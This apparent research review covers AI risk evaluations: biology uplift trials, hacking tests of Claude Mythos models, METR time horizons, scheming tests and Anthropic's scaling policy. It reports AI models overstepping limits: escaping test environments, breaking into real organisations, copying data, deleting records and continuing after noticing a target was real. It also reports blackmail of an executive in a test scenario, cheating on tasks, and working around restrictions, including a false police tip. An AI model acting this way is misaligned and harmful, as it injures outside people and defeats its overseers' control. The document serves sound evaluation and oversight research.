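The Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers at SecureBio and elsewhere published in April 2025, is the most demanding of the common question sets. Its questions are about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong, and many include an image. The designers chose problems whose answers are hard to find online and that draw on tacit knowledge, which scientists usually pick up through experience rather than from textbooks.

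Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. That sounds low partly because each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and people get credit only if they identify exactly which ones are true. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would be right one time in 16 on a question with four statements and one time in 1,024 on a question with ten. Righetti noted in a post for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists.

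*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, June 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the biology tests of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Of the three most common question sets, only the Virology Capabilities Test still left models much room to improve.

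They considered it much more informative than the other two tests. One of those measures whether models can find errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory instructions. But a real attacker could read the correct version, so it is unclear how a high score relates to an attacker's chances of success.

Ho and Berg could not judge many of the other tests because the companies had published so little about them. In an Anthropic trial on acquiring biological weapons, for example, people with only the internet scored 25%, and one of the company's thresholds for serious concern was five times that baseline, or 125%. That threshold makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic had not published the range. It is reasonable to withhold details that could help an attacker, but the range of a score is unlikely to help one. Four of the eight companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba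 and DeepSeek, had not reported any biology evaluations that Ho and Berg could find.

The tests also barely covered the two obstacles that skeptics consider most important: manual skill, which comes from practice, and a suitable laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought skeptics probably overstated the importance of manual skill, but agreed that answering them would require studies of people doing physical work.

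Ho and Berg concluded that the tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still considered Anthropic largely justified in adding stronger safeguards as a precaution in May 2025, because the tests made the danger plausible enough. These conclusions are compatible because a company can have good reason to take precautions against a danger it has not demonstrated.

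### Novices at the computer

Two studies from February 2026 tested what novices could do with the models of mid-2025. One of them, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 biology novices problems to solve entirely on a computer. The problems came from eight sets of tasks, some of which took up to 13 hours. The study again compared people who had only the internet with people who also had AI, this time a choice of several leading models.

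AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is between three and four times as high. Zhang and colleagues described this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices' results on the written question sets came from just ten people. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which most beginners lack.

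Models alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, AI alone scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%, so the novices were evidently ignoring some good answers or changing them for the worse. On one long virology task, AI gave participants no advantage. Zhang and colleagues thought this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to contribute.

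### Novices at the bench

The other February study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a wet lab, where people handle real cells and chemicals. The nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It included 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Earlier wet-lab studies of this question had been very short or had included no more than ten people.

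The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory procedures. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

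Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Other results were more favorable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%). AI users also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people in the AI group than in the internet group completed the step.

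The researchers then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison, which they had registered in advance, because they designed it after seeing how few people had finished.

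The trial is a laboratory proxy in Karnofsky's sense, and it falls short of the full experiment that Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had proposed. Participants did not have to buy equipment, find a laboratory or get past sellers' checks, and they did the tasks separately without combining them into one project. Very few finished, even though these simplifications should have made success easier.

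The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents' median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with forecasts of 30% and 40%. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, but they too expected AI to help much more than it did.

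### Later planning trials

Two later studies returned to written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) tested chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning. The biology participants had completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree in the field. One group planned with a search engine and revised its plans with a model the next day. Another had only the search engine, and a third had the model from the start. This design measured separately whether a model helps people create a plan and whether it helps them improve one.

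Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. They sometimes rated model-assisted plans as equal to the instruction an experienced teacher with a PhD might give. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a substantial gain over public tools only for radiological weapons. A model can therefore produce expert-level instructions without measurably improving people's plans over what they could write with a search engine.

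Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The trial compared Beam with the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found no statistically significant difference. It was meant to show how much Beam adds to the help people can already get from another AI model. If every company uses its rivals' latest model as the baseline, each new release may seem to add little even while the total help keeps growing. Reflection also reported that wet-lab trials for more capable models were at an early stage.

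### Why the scores did not carry over

Part of the gap between written tests and laboratory work may come from the small number of successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Only five people in the internet group finished, so the AI group would have needed about 13 finishers, or 17%, for the difference to be significant by their test. They calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* therefore concludes only that there was probably no large effect. The trial would probably have detected an effect as large as the forecasters expected, since the 27% they forecast for the AI group is 21 people, well above the 13 needed.

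The most common explanation is that lab work takes tacit skill. A written answer can't teach someone to handle a sample without contaminating it, or to see at a glance whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that novices needed to watch someone do the work. But growing cells also takes tacit skill, and novices did better at it than Hong and colleagues had expected, with or without AI. It was also the task where AI seemed to help most.

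AI was less useful for assembling DNA, although part of that task is computer work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, went back to the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. The notebooks showed that many people in the AI group who requested the right materials also requested wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original results had made hands-on work look like the main obstacle, because 56 people in that group requested the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded.

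| Outcome of the DNA task in the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong materials in their last attempt | 27 |
| Used the right materials with the wrong method | 4 |
| Chose correctly but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On this count, 31 of the 48 people who requested materials and failed had made a choice that ruled out success, whatever their manual skill. Among those who chose correctly, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% on the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given incorrect advice. They cautioned that people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the lab work, and that those who chose correctly may have been more able in general. Even so, their analysis is good evidence that tacit skill was not the only obstacle.

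*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for SecureBio, argues that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on the inexperience of potential attackers, and that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills. SecureBio helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, so it is not a neutral judge of the value of written tests. But five people in the trial completed the core tasks without AI or a teacher, which shows that some beginners can learn these skills on their own.

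Novices may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photo of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. Novices may not have known what to ask or recognized a wrong answer. In most written tests, experts write the questions and use precise technical terms. Zhang and colleagues' finding that models often did better alone fits this explanation. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging novices to ask more questions might not help.

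If skill in using a model matters, people with some training could gain more than complete beginners. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that this applies to people with basic university-level training in biology, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Righetti wanted researchers to start piloting studies of experts, though he expected these to be much harder to run. Recruiting whole teams of experts is difficult, and defining success is even harder when they are designing something new.

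The models in the trial were also out of date by the time the results appeared. Righetti wrote for METR that companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had held participants back, and coped better with poorly written questions. They expected that new trials might find a larger benefit, but people who get correct advice from a model may still fail to complete the experiment.

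Newer tests are designed to resemble laboratory work more closely without using a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because older tests use charts and images selected for publication and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another test, which measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms the model could carry out on its own. If AI could direct laboratory equipment, a novice's clumsiness would matter less, but a simulation can't show whether the real experiment would work.

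Righetti proposed running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests were still a good guide. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. He estimated that the Virology Capabilities Test had cost about $0.4 million, and another set of biology questions $2.9 million, so he thought trials were limited mainly by a shortage of people who could organize them. His plan assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result. A company that has published its model's weights can't do this, because it can't recall the copies.

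### What the evidence lets each side claim

A skeptic can fairly say that expert-level scores in 2025 did not mean a novice could do an expert's work. The largest laboratory trial found no increase in the number of people who completed the core tasks, even though the organizers supplied the laboratory and removed the models' safety filters. Specialists had expected a clear benefit. In 2026, Amazon still could not confirm a substantial gain in biological planning. A score on the Virology Capabilities Test does not measure how many people could make a weapon.

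A worried expert can answer that the trial makes only a large effect unlikely, and only for beginners using models from mid-2025. A moderate gain is still possible, and could matter if many people tried. The clearest weakness that Rodriguez and colleagues found was bad advice on a computer-based step, and models have since improved at this. The large gains that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer tasks are also evidence that AI helps with part of the process. But none of these studies has shown a novice using AI to do what Karnofsky's threshold describes.

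The trial's results changed the forecasters' estimates only slightly. Before seeing them, the forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, counting accidents as well as attacks. Parry and colleagues defined a major outbreak as one with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After the results, the estimate fell to 0.2%. For a hypothetical future trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their estimate was 0.7%. Even a fivefold gain in lab success would only about double the risk in their view, because an outbreak also depends on things that no trial of novices measures, such as whether anyone tries to cause one.

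## Hacking and autonomy: tests compared with events

The results of hacking tests are much easier to check than those of biology tests, because an attack on a computer program either works or fails. Researchers can try the attack on a private copy, and the company that makes the program can confirm the flaw and repair it. By contrast, Active Site needed 153 volunteers and eight weeks to find out whether AI advice helped beginners in a laboratory.

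Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes a benchmark called CyberGym that uses this advantage. It contains 1,507 known flaws in real software. The model reads a description of a flaw and writes an input meant to crash the program. The grader runs the input on the faulty and repaired versions, and counts a success only if the faulty one alone crashes. Nobody has to judge how convincing an answer sounds, but the scores still contain some error because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague and a model gets no credit for crashing the program through a different flaw.

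### What Anthropic and UK AISI measured

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. It had also combined several flaws into a single attack.

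Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to give selected organizations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. It offered participants up to $100 million in free use. Restricting access makes sense if the same skill would help both attackers and defenders, because it gives defenders a head start.

UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges and two simulated networks, which require a long series of steps rather than a single skill. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the April results. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute tested a newer version a month later. The table also includes two results from Anthropic.

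| Tester | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Expert-level capture-the-flag challenges | 73% success; no model could complete any before April 2025 |
| UK AISI | "The Last Ones", a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network that would take a person about 20 hours | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts in April and 6 of 10 in May |
| UK AISI | "Cooling Tower", a simulated network that includes industrial control equipment | Never completed in April; completed in 3 of 10 attempts in May |
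| Anthropic | Complete attack scenarios built by the security company Irregular | 29% success, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Anthropic | Programs that hold cryptocurrency, all of which thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025 | Exploited every flaw tested |

In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. UK AISI stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still making progress at that point, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

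The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones. They had no staff trying to stop the attack and lacked some common defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access, but drew no conclusion about well-defended ones.

### Epoch AI's outside review

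Most people could not try the model, so anyone who already distrusted Anthropic found its account hard to believe. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a skeptic who thought it "smells overhyped" and wanted to know how much people had helped the model find the flaws. Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours published an alarmed video within days of the announcement, but later wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that he was "50/50" on the question.

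In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and assessed finding flaws separately from exploiting them, both of which an attacker needs to do. For exploitation, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

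Some skeptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI said they were partly right, because several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. Many of the benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models. Like those early comparisons, ARC's 2023 test of GPT-4 used an unfinished version of the model.

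Epoch AI was less sure about the model's ability to find flaws, since models already scored close to the maximum on every benchmark for that skill. So it counted the serious vulnerabilities that 21 notable organizations recorded. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as an elite security researcher.

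These flaws were real, but the organizations were searching much harder than before. If a company triples its search effort and finds three times as many flaws, we can't tell whether its new model is better than the old one. To compare them fairly, evaluators would need to run an older model on the same code with the same budget.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, comes closer to such a comparison because other AI tools had already examined its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it is one of the most thoroughly checked in the world, so there may have been little left to find.

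Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. It thought the main improvement in finding flaws was that the model raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That can matter a lot, because people have to examine every reported flaw before repairing it.

The review supports Anthropic's main warning more than it supports the skeptics. Epoch AI expected that if such models became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks. Skeptics had noted that GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but only a few weeks had passed, and a model's skill does not determine how many people will use it for attacks.

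### How METR measures autonomy

An AI system would need more than hacking skills to escape human control. It would probably have to work for a long time without help, recover from mistakes and complete many different tasks. METR's best-known measure of this ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a four-hour time horizon may therefore finish a four-hour task in a few minutes, or spend much longer than four hours and fail.

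Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR has skilled people do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

Suppose a model tries four tasks eight times each:

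| Time a skilled person needs | Model's successes | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 of 8 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 6 of 8 | 73% |
| 4 hours | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 2 of 8 | 26% |

The curve has the form p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × d)), where d is the number of times the task's length would have to double to reach the time horizon, and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In this made-up example, s is about 0.5 and the time horizon is about four hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which for the model in this example is a little over half an hour.

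METR first published its time-horizon measure in March 2025, when the best models scored about an hour. It estimated that time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

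UK AISI has used a similar measure for hacking. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed substantially above even the faster trend.

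### What a time horizon leaves out

The most common criticism is that the tasks come from a narrow range of work. METR's own *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) noted that all the original tasks involved software engineering or research. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objected that researchers, engineers and businesspeople often share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers, although it measures only software tasks.

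Software work also suits AI training because computers can check many of the answers. METR's November tests therefore included some work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the computer scientists who had argued that safety is not a property of a model, welcomed the broader tests and said the results did not surprise him.

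Long tasks are also scarce and expensive. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January update (METR, 2026) would take a person eight hours or more. Timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its estimated time horizon depends heavily on a few results and on the assumed shape of the fitted curve. METR's newer tasks reduce this problem, but if models keep improving at the current pace, those tasks will soon be too short as well.

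These criticisms make it hard to predict from 27 hours of software work how well an AI system would do the work of lawyers or scientists, or survive on its own. They cast less doubt on the trend. A 2025 model could finish one-hour programming tasks, and its successors can finish tasks of a day or more. Even if the newer models handle office politics badly, they can do much more without help.

A time horizon also measures capability, not propensity. A model that can't reliably finish an hour's work is very unlikely to evade its operators for weeks, so a short time horizon is good evidence against an imminent loss of control. A long time horizon removes that evidence, but doesn't show that the model would try to evade its operators.

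METR has therefore used other evidence too. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarizes METR's evaluation of GPT-5, in which an automated monitor read the model's written reasoning. The monitor helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but it also caught many cases of cheating on tasks. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether anything might make the results misleading. Such answers are useful only if the company is honest and knows its model well.

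METR has also studied companies' use of AI to build better AI, another capability on Shevlane and colleagues' list. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), METR estimated in November 2026 that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as the company's historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. This estimate is closer to a real event than a test score is, because it concerns work the company actually did. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check how METR reached its estimate.

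### The dispute over tests for scheming

Other tests look for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's or user's. The best-known example is a set of fictional scenarios from Anthropic in which a model works for a company and reads its emails. In one, the model learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Models from several companies threatened to reveal the affair. In other scenarios, models took part in corporate espionage or acted in ways that would have led to someone's death.

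In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Chris Summerfield of UK AISI and his colleagues criticized this kind of research and compared it with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she might only have been naming the water and then the bird.

Summerfield and colleagues thought that researchers studying AI scheming risked repeating the ape researchers' mistakes: seeing human traits too readily in another kind of agent, relying heavily on striking anecdotes, and lacking a clear theory of what they were testing. They wanted the research to continue, but with clearer hypotheses, proper control conditions and more careful use of words like "pretend". In the blackmail scenario, for example, testers could remove the plan to replace the model. If the threats continued,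 self-preservation would be a poor explanation for them.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, pointed out that people who already fear scheming and people who are skeptical of it both read the blackmail result as confirmation. The first group sees a model doing what the theory predicted, while the skeptics see a model continuing a story in which the testers made blackmail the obvious next step. A result that fits both views equally well gives neither group much reason to change its mind.

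Anthropic later traced the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This supports the skeptic's view that the model was imitating a familiar story. But a model that imitates such a story while it has access to a real company's email could still do harm.

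Anthropic also argues that these tests are worthwhile because they give researchers concrete examples of threats that would otherwise be abstract. Once researchers have seen a model alter records, hide a code change or mislabel a transcript, they can measure how often this happens and build safeguards against it. This is a good reply to the charge that the tests are useless, since a developer can reduce the rate at which a model hides code changes without knowing whether the model "wants" anything. It is a weaker reply to the charge that researchers exaggerate what the results show about future models.

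Improvement on the tests is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that newer models had stopped blackmailing people in the original scenarios, but models have become good at recognizing tests. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the developer and blogger Simon Willison, the model often wrote that it was in a test when it faced extreme scenarios like these. Anthropic was not confident that the results showed how the model would behave in a real situation, and chose not to report them in full.

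### When the tests reached real systems

The first evidence from real situations came in July 2026, during testing. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment while taking the CyberGym benchmark. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

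The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises and had been told they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the exercises. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

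| Model | What it did | What it did when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a company that had the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Wrote that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then got into a security company's database | Kept writing that it was in a simulation, and continued |
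| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Eventually concluded that the target was real, and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, which was its usual practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

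That is about one run in five, compared with six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, in Anthropic's first review. The two rates aren't comparable, because the exercises and models differed and most of the runs Anthropic reviewed gave the model much less reason to go online. Still, the difference shows that a very low rate across all tests can hide a high rate in one setting.

Real events have confirmed what the hacking tests found. UK AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack weakly defended networks, and similar models have broken into real ones. Basic techniques were enough in Anthropic's three original incidents. When Anthropic disclosed them, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the attack. UK AISI correctly said that its simulated networks were easier targets because nobody was defending them, but some real networks were evidently no better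 protected.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). The models had incorrect instructions, and in their written reasoning they often described the internet as a simulation. On September 9, after a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts of what they believed.

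The company had since run experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 at different points in the incident, changed the evidence it saw and watched whether its actions changed. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit that it might cause harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier part of the run were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

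Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was willing to cause harm to finish its task. These experiments are the kind of controls that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. In this case, the controls made the finding more worrying, because the simplest reading of the model's words had been the most reassuring one.

The incidents still don't match the usual picture of scheming. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other copies of themselves or tried to hide what they had done. Carlsmith's loss-of-control argument involves systems that seek power for their own ends, which these incidents don't show. But the models did work around barriers in pursuit of a narrow objective, which is one step in that argument. Such behavior can also harm people whether or not the model is scheming.

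Anthropic found milder examples when it looked beyond hacking tests. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes models that got around restrictions on data or submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In one case, reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

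Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins and said they had minimal effects. It described most of them as "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The pattern is more important than any single case because it appeared in ordinary web tasks as well as in exercises where the model's job was to attack something.

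The company's tests of propensity had not predicted the break-ins. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) had called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, while noting that it sometimes worked around obstacles in unacceptable ways. Testers therefore knew about the tendency but underestimated how much harm it could cause. Before releasing Mythos 5, they had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its intended limits. Shevlane and colleagues had expected this kind of gap in tests of propensity.

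Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models caused harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. That was true in this test, so Anthropic could not be sure how they would behave on the real internet.

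## What companies did near their thresholds

A test protects people only if the company acts on the result. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is the best place to check whether companies do this, because it has been in force the longest. It was the first policy of its kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI. Anthropic used to describe the policy as a public promise not to train or release models able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

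Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had wanted the policy to make its own teams treat safeguards as a condition for launching a model, and to put pressure on rivals to adopt similar rules. When a model crossed an important threshold, Anthropic would show the evidence to governments and other companies and urge them to act too. It expected that one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels, and hoped that governments would see the danger by then and help.

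### From the first version to the third safety level

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of its revisions.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Sets safety levels, with a pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Requires tests every six months instead of every three |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programs and splits the one for AI research in two |
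| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Exempts level 3 security from having to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy and drops the commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and states that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, request outside reviews |
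| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

When Anthropic published version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it admitted that it had not fully complied with version 1.0. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests could not establish the safety margin that the policy required for further scaling.

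Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. A three-day delay hardly matters, but the gaps in elicitation could have mattered, because poor elicitation can make a model look much weaker than it is. Anthropic began tracking those gaps. It dealt with the other two problems by relaxing the rules. It doubled the interval between tests and acknowledged in the policy that it could not yet predict the margin with confidence.

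In May 2025, Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time. The safeguards that affect users are mainly classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous content. They are meant to stop people with fairly modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated the safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low, although it had not established that its model could give such people dangerous help.

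In this case Anthropic followed its if-then commitment, and applied the safeguards before anyone had confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. Karnofsky had recommended this kind of buffer in 2024. Anthropic found that it could run the safeguards at a reasonable cost, and it has kept improving them.

The record on security is less clear. Level 3 also required better protection against theft of the model's weights, though earlier versions of the policy did not require it to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. In the month it activated level 3, Anthropic extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders, which it called a minor revision. The exception may be realistic, since it is very hard to stop skilled employees who have authorized access. But a threshold gives outsiders less assurance if the company can reduce the required safeguards as a model approaches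 it.

### The zone of ambiguity

The safeguards worked better than the plan to use the thresholds to create more agreement about risk. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that this plan "did not play out in practice", although it had seen some increase in agreement. Several models had clearly come close to a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had crossed it.

Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in its evidence about risk and gave biology as the example. Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, though it found those results ambiguous too. By the time such a trial ends, companies have more powerful models.

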